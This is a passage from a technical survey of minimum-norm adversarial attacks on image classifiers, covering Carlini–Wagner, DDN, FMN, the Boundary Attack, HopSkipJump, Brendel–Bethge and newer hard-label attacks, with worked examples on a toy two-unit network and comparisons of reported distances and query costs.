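Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, which it generally isn't for a neural network. Cross-entropy is also a poor measure of whether the network predicts the target class. If the target has probability 0.40 and two other classes have 0.30 each, the network predicts the target, and the loss is 0.92. If the target has probability 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the network predicts the other class, even though the loss is only 0.80.

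### A penalty on the logits

Carlini and Wagner, who built their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation and defeated it, compared seven penalties. The one they chose is

g(x′) = max(0, maxₖ≠ₜ fₖ(x′) − fₜ(x′)),

where t is the target class and the f's are logits. It is positive while some rival beats the target, and zero as soon as the target ties or wins. The attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·g(x + δ).

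On digits, the perturbations averaged 1.94 in ℓ2 for the easiest target and 6.03 for the hardest with this penalty, compared with 2.46 and 7.76 with cross-entropy. The same formula with probabilities in place of logits did much worse, failing on 20% of the images for the easiest target and 82% for the hardest.

The attack uses logits rather than probabilities because the size and classification terms have to stay in balance throughout the descent. Probabilities barely change near an image that the network classifies confidently, but change quickly near the boundary. For one loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the descent is therefore about half a million times too large at the boundary, and the descent lowers the classification penalty while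 barely limiting the perturbation's size. The target's logit was close to linear along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9, so one value of c can work throughout.

To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner replace δ by a new variable w, with

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, so any unconstrained optimiser works. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a form of gradient descent with momentum and a separate step size for each coordinate. The gradient with respect to w carries a factor 2x(1 − x) for a pixel of value x, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at x = 0.01, so nearly black or white pixels respond weakly at first. This did no visible harm to the results, as clipping each pixel after every step instead gave average distances within 3% of those from the substitution. Clipping inside the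 objective gave distances 12–24% longer, because the gradient vanishes for any pixel that has moved outside the range.

Pixels in an image file are also whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack's result must be rounded. Rounding hardly matters for large perturbations, but Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ perturbations on ImageNet averaged 0.004 for the easiest target, which is one step on that scale. If rounding undoes the attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

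### The search over c

The right c differs from image to image, and a short calculation gives the reason. If the descent stops just short of the boundary, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so 2δ = −c∇g. To reach the boundary at distance d, it therefore needs

c = 2d / ‖∇g‖.

Inputs need a large c if they are far from the boundary or if the score changes slowly around them. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and that adversarially trained networks often needed higher values.

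Carlini and Wagner run a binary search for each image, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, to find the smallest c that works. They report that this choice gives a distance within 5% of optimal for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%. "Optimal" here means the result of the same attack with the best c, so these figures don't measure how close the attack comes to the true margin.

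To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each. That is 200,000 gradients for one image and one target, or 1.8 million for all nine wrong digits. Many of these steps were a precaution, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps. Later comparisons often use nine values of c and stop a run early if it makes no progress. Even so, Rony and colleagues counted an average of 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

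### The same search on the two-unit network

Even a perfect search over c can miss the minimal perturbation, as the two-unit network from the first section shows. The network's score at (1, 0) is 1, and the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(0, f). We use small gradient steps and no change of variables to keep the arithmetic simple.

Near the input, only the first unit is active. If x₁ rises by δ₁, the objective is δ₁² + c(1 − 0.5δ₁), which is smallest at δ₁ = c/4. The gradient has no component along x₂, so gradient descent stays on the line x₂ = 0.

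| c | Where the descent stops | Score there | Global minimum of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.125, 0) | 0.94 | (1.125, 0) |
| 1 | (1.25, 0) | 0.875 | (1.092, 0.738) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1.092, 0.738) |
| 8 | (3, 0) | 0 | (1.092, 0.738) |
| 20 | (3, 0) | 0 | (1.092, 0.738) |

The class doesn't change for any c below 8. For c ≥ 8, the descent ends at (3, 0), so the binary search converges to c = 8 and returns a distance of 2, while the true margin is 0.744.

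For every c above about 0.574, the global minimum of the penalised problem is the true minimal perturbation. The formula for c gives 2 × 0.744/4.031 ≈ 0.369 at the true nearest point and 2 × 2/0.5 = 8 at (3, 0). An observer who sees only the second value has nothing to compare it with, so a clean threshold at c = 8, with failures below and successes above, looks like the result of a successful search.

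To avoid local minima, Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting from random points in a ball around the input, with a radius equal to the best distance so far. About a third of the disc of radius 2 around (1, 0) lies above x₂ = 0.5, where the second unit is on. The descent reaches (1.092, 0.738) from nearly all of those points. As with FAB's restarts, this result depends on the network having only two inputs. Carlini and colleagues measured a gap of about 12% between the attack's ℓ∞ distances and the exact ones on a small digit classifier, and they attribute it to local minima.

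### Changing the norm after every step: DDN

Rony and colleagues remove c altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps a current radius ε and puts every perturbation exactly at that distance from the input. In each step it

1. moves by a length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy, away from the original class;
2. multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the previous point was misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it was not;
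3. rescales the perturbation to length ε and clips the pixels to the valid range.

The attack uses only the gradient's direction, so the widely varying lengths of cross-entropy gradients don't matter unless the gradients round to zero. In the experiments, ε started at 1, γ was 0.05, and α fell gradually from 1 to 0.01. This γ was chosen because it is about the value needed to shrink ε from 1 to the smallest possible change to an image, one intensity level in one pixel, in 100 iterations.

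The attack can achieve a precision finer than 5% even with γ fixed at 5%. When it alternates between the two sides of the boundary, each pair of steps multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, shrinking it by 0.25%. On the two-unit network, ε grows for 15 steps until it reaches 2.079 and the class changes. By step 45 the attack has found a perturbation of size 2.002. It has also moved only along x₁, for the same reason as before.

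The table gives mean ℓ2 distances over successful attacks on standard networks, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine values of c | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini–Wagner, one fixed c | 1.59 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
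| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |
| DeepFool | 1.97 (98) | 0.180 (25) | 0.380 (41) |

On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN produced perturbations within 5% of the size that the full search over c reached with 540 times as many gradients. On ImageNet, DDN found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack and processed 1,000 images in under ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours. DDN also had the harder task, because it rounded pixels to 256 levels at every step.

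Published comparisons of DeepFool with the Carlini–Wagner attack disagree. On ImageNet, DeepFool reached a smaller average distance with 41 gradients than the Carlini–Wagner attack did with 21,309, though it failed on 1.5% of the images (and on a quarter of them on MNIST). Carlini and Wagner had reported the opposite, with DeepFool at 0.91 and their own attack at 0.32. On CIFAR-10, they reported that DeepFool's distance was five times their attack's, while Rony and colleagues found a difference of 16% with the same architecture. These discrepancies probably come from the implementations and the trained networks as much as from the algorithms, so a ranking based on any one comparison is unreliable.

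Attacks also miss the smallest perturbation on different images. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average size of 2.08 and DDN's had an average of 1.84. Taking the smallest perturbation for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the average to 1.69. DDN had the lowest average of the three attacks, but it evidently missed a smaller perturbation for many images.

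### FMN: a local estimate of the distance, in several norms

DDN works only for ℓ2. It rescales every perturbation to an exact length, which in other norms, especially sparse ones, stops the attack from exploring nearby directions. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) keeps the adjustable radius ε but treats it as an upper limit. Its attack, FMN, takes a gradient step and shortens the perturbation only if it is larger than ε.

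The penalty is again a difference of logits, L, equal to the original class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The radius then follows one of three rules.

| Situation | New radius |
|---|---|
| No misclassified point found so far | ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q |
| One found earlier, but the current point is not misclassified | ε(1 + γ) |
| The current point is misclassified | ε(1 − γ), or the smallest size found so far if that is less |

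The first rule applies the affine formula from the start of this report at the current point, with q the index of the dual norm. The user doesn't have to guess an initial radius, and the attack reaches the boundary quickly. After that, γ shrinks over the run from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, which damps the oscillation across the boundary. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), instead starts with an infinite radius so that the radius doesn't restrict the first steps.

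Only the way the attack shortens the perturbation depends on the norm. For ℓ2 it scales the perturbation down, for ℓ∞ it clips each coordinate at ε, for ℓ1 it uses a standard fast projection, and for ℓ0 it keeps only the ε largest changes. Each step needs one gradient, whereas a step of FAB needs one for every class.

Pintor and colleagues gave each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run. These are the median ℓ2 distances they found, with the number of passes each attack took to get within 10% of its final result.

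| Network | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 1.45 (14) | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 1.36 (60) | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| MNIST, certified training | 2.97 (532) | – | 0.79 (474) | 0.94 (190) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 0.66 (18) | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |

The limited budget affects the Carlini–Wagner attack most, since the attack has to divide its steps among nine values of c. The distance it found was more than three times FMN's on the adversarially trained digit classifier, but only 10% longer on the CIFAR-10 network, where the attack converged in 67 passes.

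Each image takes more than 1,000 passes in total, because its reported distance is the best of 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points. With one setting for all images, FMN's median on the adversarially trained digit classifier rose from 1.23 to 1.42 and DDN's from 1.71 to 2.01. FMN's clearest advantage was in ℓ1, where its median on the CIFAR-10 network was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. FMN did worse than DDN on the network with certified training, and Pintor and colleagues suspect this was because of noisy gradients and flat regions around the images.

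On the two-unit network, the first rule immediately sets ε to 1/0.5 = 2. This is the distance to a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest, and FMN moves towards (3, 0) like the other attacks. FMN can also start from a misclassified input. It then searches the line between that input and the original for a point close to the boundary, halving the interval ten times, before running as usual. Starting from (1, 2), the search reaches the boundary at (1, 0.75), and the attack then moves along the boundary to (1.092, 0.738). Starting from (4, 0), it would still end at (3, 0).

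### Updating the penalty weight during the run

One can also keep the penalty and let the attack correct its weight as it goes. This is the idea of the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique in constrained optimisation. In its usual form, with a weight μ that starts at zero and a fixed constant ρ, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + max(0, μ + ρf)² / (2ρ)

and then replaces μ by max(0, μ + ρf). As long as the score f is positive, μ grows. If the perturbation overshoots and f is negative, μ falls.

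With ρ = 8 on the two-unit network, the first minimisation from (1, 0) gives δ₁ = 1, where the score is 0.5, so μ becomes 4. The second gives δ₁ = 1.5 and μ = 6, and the third gives δ₁ = 1.75 and μ = 7. The errors halve each time, and μ converges to 8, the value that the binary search over c finds, without any run having to restart with a new weight.

ALMA, an attack built on this method, updates the weight after individual gradient steps, without waiting for each minimisation to finish. Unlike DDN, the method never projects onto a ball, so it suits any measure of distance with a usable gradient. But ALMA still adjusts the weight using only the score at the current point, and on the two-unit network the weight converges to 8, whereas the global solution needs 0.369.

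### Norms without a usable gradient

Gradient descent works poorly on the ℓ∞ norm because the norm's gradient affects only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, a descent step lowers the first and may raise the second, and the next step does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the norm with the sum, over all pixels, of the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 whenever all the changes are below it.

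The ℓ0 norm is even harder to minimise because it counts changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. Carlini and Wagner instead run the ℓ2 attack, estimate each pixel's contribution as its change times the gradient, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. On MNIST this needed 8.5 pixels on average for the easiest target, while an earlier attack that added pixels one pair at a time needed 17 or more. The remaining set is minimal in that the attack fails if another pixel is frozen, but a different, smaller set may exist.

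σ-zero instead gives the count a slope. It replaces the ℓ0 norm by the smooth sum

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

with a small positive σ. An unchanged pixel adds 0, and a change much larger than √σ adds nearly 1. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The gradient now pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, which is what a sparse perturbation requires. Small changes shrink without ever quite vanishing, so the attack also sets those below a threshold to exactly zero and adjusts the threshold as it runs.

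The two-unit network shows the effect. The ℓ2 solution from (1, 0) changes x₁ by 0.092 and x₂ by 0.738, giving a smooth count of about 1.89. Changing x₂ alone by 0.75 also reaches the boundary, with a count of 0.998. Minimising the smooth count between these points reduces the change in x₁ to zero, and the result has the exact ℓ0 margin of 1.

### Searching over ε with a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the margin if it is run at several values of ε and the smallest successful value is kept. Carlini and Wagner did this with the iterative gradient sign method, an ℓ∞ form of projected gradient descent (PGD). For the easiest target, its average distance was 0.14 on MNIST and 0.0078 on CIFAR-10. Their own ℓ∞ attack averaged 0.13 and 0.0092, and was ten times slower. Their attack did better on the hardest targets, with a distance of 0.019 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.023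 for the iterative method.

Bisection requires one full attack for each ε it tries. It needs ten runs to locate the margin to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 40 steps per run, that takes 400 gradient computations, or 4,000 with ten random starts. Stronger attacks require much more computation. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, takes up to 7,566 forward and backward passes at a single ε, so ten values could take over 75,000.

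Bisection also relies on an assumption that a real attack may violate. If an adversarial input exists within 0.3, one exists within 0.4 as well, but an attack with limited steps can succeed at 0.3 and fail at 0.4. The search would then discard the whole range below 0.4. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, saw something similar when they limited the change to each coordinate in ℓ1 attacks. Against one ImageNet network, a tight limit raised an attack's success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%, although it only removed options. They attribute such increases to optimisation with finite computation. (The restricted runs also used a different projection, which may account for part of the increase, and they did not vary ε itself.)

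Random starts help PGD least when ε is just above the margin, where bisection depends most on PGD being accurate. On the two-unit network, the ℓ∞ margin is 0.667. At ε = 0.7, PGD succeeds only if its random start has x₂ above 0.5, which happens one time in seven, so ten starts all fail about 21% of the time. Bisection would then search only above 0.7. Without random starts, PGD moves only along x₁, and bisection returns 2.

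A minimum-norm attack avoids the repeated runs and is not necessarily weaker at a given ε. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, using one ε per norm and 1,000 queries for each attack. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons, for example 65.8% against 61.7% on ResNet-18 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.15, and equalled PGD in the sixth, although only PGD was given ε in advance.

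## The Boundary Attack: starting from a misclassified point and moving closer

The attacks so far usually start at or near the original input and follow gradients to the boundary, which on the two-unit network leads them from (1, 0) to (3, 0). An attack can also start from any input that the network assigns to another class, then reduce the distance to the original without leaving that class. Its current distance is therefore always an upper bound on the margin, and it needs only the network's predicted class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which works this way, partly because many deployed systems don't reveal gradients or scores.

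### The random walk

Let x be the original input, x̃ the current misclassified point and D the distance between them. For an untargeted attack, the first x̃ is an image of random pixel values, redrawn until the network misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, the first x̃ is any image of the target class. The Boundary Attack then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a random vector with independent Gaussian coordinates, scale it to length δD and add it to x̃.
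2. Move the result back to distance D from x, so that the step so far is purely sideways.
3. If the network still misclassifies this point, move it a distance εD straight towards x.
4. If the network misclassifies the final point too, make it the new x̃. If either check fails, keep the old one.

Suppose the attack is at (1, 1) on the two-unit network, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. A sideways step to the right leads to (1.100, 0.995), and the inward step then leads to (1.095, 0.945). Both points are misclassified, so the attack accepts the move and D falls from 1 to 0.95.

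The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps from a point on it should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attack reduces δ. It raises δ when the share is near or above half. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often the inward step succeeds, and has converged when ε approaches zero.

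The two-unit network shows why this works. From (1, 0.75), a short sideways step stays misclassified if it goes right but not if it goes left, so half of the sideways steps succeed, as expected. At the nearest boundary point, (1.092, 0.738), the circle of radius D only touches the boundary, so every sideways step fails and the step sizes shrink.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with two gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. They report squared distances, and the last column below gives the ratios of the unsquared distances.

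| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median ℓ2 distance, relative to DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 1.71 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1.15 |

The Boundary Attack's median distance was 14% shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's on a CIFAR-10 network and 28% longer on a digit classifier. So the attack can find perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but on ResNet-50 it needed roughly 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool.

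The attack takes so many steps mostly because images have so many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates, and a random direction typically has only about 1/√d, or 1/388, of its length along any particular useful direction. Each step therefore makes only slight progress, and the walk needs very many of them. It needs far fewer to find a perturbation that people can't see than to estimate the margin.

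### Where the walk starts

The walk can begin with a binary search towards x, as FMN does when it starts from a misclassified input. From (1, 1), this search ends at (1, 0.75), whose distance from x is within 1% of the exact margin. A walk along the boundary from there leads to the nearest point.

From (4, 0), the same search ends at (3, 0), a local minimum along the boundary at distance 2. The route to the nearer stretch passes the corner at (3, 0.5), which is 2.06 from the input, and the Boundary Attack never accepts an increase in distance. It can therefore escape only with a single sideways jump of more than about a quarter of D. Since all shorter steps from (3, 0) fail, the adjustment rule reduces δ, and such a jump soon becomes impossible.

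Without the initial binary search, the walk from (4, 0) might still find the nearer stretch. As long as D is above 2.06, misclassified points connect the two stretches, and the walk may drift upwards before it closes in. Its result then depends on chance as well as on the starting point.

Bad starts are common on this network. Straight lines from (1, 0) meet the boundary across 270 degrees of directions. In 166 of those degrees, they meet the part of the boundary from which descending along it reaches the true minimum. In the other 104, they meet the line x₁ = 3, which gives a bad start.

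The evidence from real networks is mixed. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and found that it converged to two different minima at similar distances. They concluded that the attack is very stable across starting points. However, this was a single image, and runs that reach similar distances can all miss a nearer part of the boundary.

The starting point seems to matter more for targeted attacks. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested an attack that draws its starting directions from images of the target class. Within 5,000 queries and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, 40.2% of their attacks on an ImageNet network succeeded with one such image and 77.4% with 30. Some of this gain is specific to their method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. Only about 10% of the directions they derived from a target image in this way ever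 reached the target class, so extra images also help the attack find a usable starting direction.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the normal from yes-or-no answers

Each step the Boundary Attack rejects shows which side of the boundary the rejected point is on, but the attack doesn't use this information. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this kind of information to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

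Suppose x̃ is on the boundary. The attack draws B random unit vectors u₁, …, u_B and checks the class at each point x̃ + δu_b, where δ is now a small fixed distance. Let φ_b be 1 if that point is misclassified and −1 if it is not. The estimate is

v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b.

The estimate adds the vectors that lead across the boundary and subtracts the others. Their components along the boundary cancel on average, which leaves the direction perpendicular to it. At (1, 0.75) on the two-unit network, the true normal is at 83 degrees to the horizontal. Four vectors (right, up, left and down) give an estimate of 45 degrees, and eight evenly spaced ones give 67.5 degrees.

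Each round of HopSkipJump estimates the normal at x̃, takes a step along it, and then does a binary search back towards x. The step in round t starts at length D/√t, and the attack halves it until the result is misclassified. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with √t.

The step along the normal moves away from the original input, but the line back to the input crosses the boundary at a closer point. With the exact normal, the first step from (1, 0.75) reaches (1.093, 1.494), and the search back toward the input at (1, 0) ends at (1.046, 0.744). This reduces the distance from 0.750 to 0.7456 and the excess over the true margin from 0.8% to 0.2%.

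Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if the score is smooth and the exact gradient replaces the estimate. Their theorem covers steps of length D/t^q with ½ < q < 1, which excludes the q = ½ used in the attack. It also guarantees only that the limit is a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, such as (3, 0). From there, the step along the true normal leads to (5, 0), and the binary search returns to (3, 0).

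### When the point is slightly off the boundary

A binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. HopSkipJump keeps the misclassified end of the final interval, so its point x̃ is a small distance h beyond the boundary. If the boundary is flat there, x̃ + δu is on the original side only when the component of u along the normal is below −h/δ. In d dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√d in size. If h/δ is much larger than this, nearly all the answers are the same, and the estimate is little more than an average of random vectors.

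For example, with 784 inputs, h = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, about one probe in 400 falls on the original side, so a hundred probes would probably all fall on the other side.

A larger δ avoids this, but then the curvature of the boundary distorts the estimate. For a point exactly on the boundary, Chen and colleagues show that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

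1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖₂²),

where S is the score difference and L limits how fast its gradient changes. To keep this error independent of d, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

To balance the two errors, they set δ to D/d for ℓ2 and continue the binary search until the remaining interval is at most D/d^1.5, with D measured before the search. Then h/δ is at most 1/√d, so even in the worst case about 16% of the probes fall on the original side of a flat boundary. Each query halves the interval, so the search takes only about 15 queries for a digit image and 26 for a large ImageNet photograph.

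The attack also subtracts the average answer from every φ_b. If 84 of 100 answers are 1 and 16 are −1, the average is 0.68, so the common answers become 0.32 and the rare ones −1.68. This makes the estimate depend less on the direction in which the random vectors happen to point on average.

These are the median ℓ2 distances that Chen and colleagues report after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Network and goal | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
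|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 / 5.45 / 1.50 | 2.46 / 1.67 / 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), untargeted | 2.78 / 2.34 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.21 / 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), targeted | 87.49 / 82.91 / 40.92 | 71.99 / 38.79 / 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original input with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On MNIST, the better estimate saved queries, but the two attacks ended up at almost the same distance.

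Neither attack needs the model to have gradients. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a classifier that turns every pixel into 0 or 1 and then applies a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With the more robust of two pixel thresholds, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 in 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at a median of 5 after 25,000.

### The Brendel–Bethge attack: following the boundary with true gradients

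If gradients are available, there is no need to estimate the normal. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, kept the misclassified starting point but replaced the random steps with calculated ones. Their method is usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack.

It starts from the nearest image in the dataset that the network assigns to another class, and uses up to ten steps of binary search to reach the boundary. Let f be the difference between the original class's logit and the highest other logit, so that f = 0 on the boundary. At each point x̃, the attack finds the step s that solves

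minimise ‖x̃ + s − x‖ₚ

subject to f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)·s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and every coordinate of x̃ + s between 0 and 1.

The new point should be as close to the original input as possible while staying on the plane that locally approximates the boundary. (The constraint in the paper has the opposite sign on f(x̃), which would move the point away from the boundary.) The limit r keeps the step within a region where this approximation is good. General-purpose solvers were too slow for this problem, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

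FAB also uses local planes near the boundary, but it starts from the original input and has to find the boundary first. On the two-unit network, the result of starting from a misclassified point instead depends on which point is used. From (1, 1), the binary search ends at (1, 0.75), where the second unit is on and the gradient includes its effect. From there, the step to the exact nearest point has length 0.093, so the attack reaches it in one step if r allows a step that long. From (4, 0), the search ends at (3, 0), where the best step is zero. True gradients speed up the descent along the boundary but don't remove this dependence on the start.

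On all six networks tested, the attack found smaller ℓ2 perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it at least matched DDN. These are the median distances on four of the networks.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, certified training | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
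| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack is large on the two defended digit classifiers and small on the other two networks. One plausible reason is that gradients around the original image are a poor guide on those digit classifiers, as they are at (1, 0) on the two-unit network. The attack reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.0% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0006, while the better of two versions of projected gradient descent reduced it to 50.2%.

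The ℓ2 attack generally needed only 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final distance, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often needed several hundred. Neither figure includes tuning, because Brendel and colleagues chose the best settings separately for every query budget. The distances in the table are also the best of five repetitions with several settings. Using one setting instead of eight made the results only 4% worse, but using one setting and one repetition made them 15–19% worse. A single run of this attack can therefore also miss the smallest perturbation it can find.

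### What a gradient is worth

How much information does an attack lose when it sees only the class? Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for an estimator closely related to HopSkipJump's. It combines the signs from q random directions that are perpendicular to one another. The squared cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is, on average,

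(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d.

For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528 and q = 100, the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 59,000 queries, whereas a single backward pass gives the exact gradient. Even with q = d, or one query per coordinate, the cosine is only about 0.8, because each query gives the sign of a slope but not its size.

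HopSkipJump still works with such poor estimates because a step with only a small component in the right direction makes some progress, and the binary search then measures the new distance accurately. The table below compares what each attack needs. The numbers come from different experiments, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Attack | Information used | Starting point | Reported cost |
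|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | scores and gradients | original input | 44 passes on ResNet-50 |
| Carlini–Wagner | scores and gradients | original input | 32,000 passes on ResNet-50 |
| Brendel–Bethge | scores and gradients | misclassified input | about 10–20 queries to come close to convergence |
| HopSkipJump | predicted class | misclassified input | not converged after 25,000 queries on ImageNet |
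| Boundary Attack | predicted class | misclassified input | 1,200,000 passes on ResNet-50 |

How much extra queries help depends on how far the attack still is from the minimal distance. Raising HopSkipJump's query limit from 5,000 to 20,000 reduced its median untargeted distance by 63% on ImageNet, 38% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on MNIST. An evaluator who stops after a fixed number of queries therefore overestimates margins more for networks with large inputs, even if those networks are no more robust.

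Chen and colleagues report that targeted HopSkipJump matched the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. Their similar claim for ImageNet is weaker because it compares untargeted HopSkipJump with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, and targeted attacks are harder. With both attacks targeted, the Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.96, while HopSkipJump's was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

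### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks that use only the predicted class need considerably fewer queries than HopSkipJump. Xu and colleagues propose one, ARS-OPT, which searches for the direction in which a ray from the original input first meets the other class at the shortest distance. Measuring this distance takes a binary search, but checking whether a slightly different direction has a shorter one takes a single query, at the current distance along the new ray. ARS-OPT adds momentum to Sign-OPT, an earlier attack of this kind, and estimates the gradient at a point somewhat ahead of the current direction.

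The variant ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the 268,203 dimensions of the larger test images. By the formula above, this improves the estimate if the smaller space contains more than 3.5% of the gradient's squared length. QEBA, which is based on HopSkipJump, and CGBA-H, which searches along semicircles, also reduce the number of dimensions. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on two ImageNet networks after 4,000 and 10,000 queries.

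| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 26.31 / 11.65 | 27.32 / 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.27 / 8.79 | 26.41 / 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 24.24 / 9.30 | 20.04 / 7.21 |
| CGBA-H | 7.83 / 4.10 | 17.01 / 7.81 |
| QEBA | 8.08 / 3.66 | 16.99 / 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 10.38 / 3.92 | 10.61 / 3.99 |

On both networks, ARS-OPT-S got closer with 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 10,000. ARS-OPT-S was clearly the best of these attacks on the Swin Transformer. On Inception-v4, the older QEBA and CGBA-H were ahead of it at 4,000 queries, and QEBA was still slightly ahead at 10,000. Much of the gain comes from the smaller space. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT without the smaller space did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, which has no momentum.

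Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method converges faster than Sign-OPT if the distance is a smooth and convex function of the direction. It isn't convex on the two-unit network. As the direction from (1, 0) turns upwards from the horizontal, the distance rises from 2 to 2.06 before it falls to 0.744, so a local search that starts in the horizontal direction stays there.

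The distances in this table are much larger than the median of 2.30 that Chen and colleagues report for HopSkipJump on ImageNet after 5,000 queries. The networks and image sizes differ, and a mean is more sensitive than a median to images on which the attack stays far from the original. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network, the distance reached and how the distances were averaged.

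For targeted attacks within a fixed ℓ∞ distance, Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay needed the fewest queries of the six attacks they compared. On ImageNet, it reached a 20% success rate after 641 queries and 30% after 1,647, while HopSkipJump needed 1,557 and 4,043. But the permitted distance of 0.2 is a fifth of the pixel range, so these figures measure how quickly an attack finds a fairly large perturbation, not how quickly it approaches the margin.

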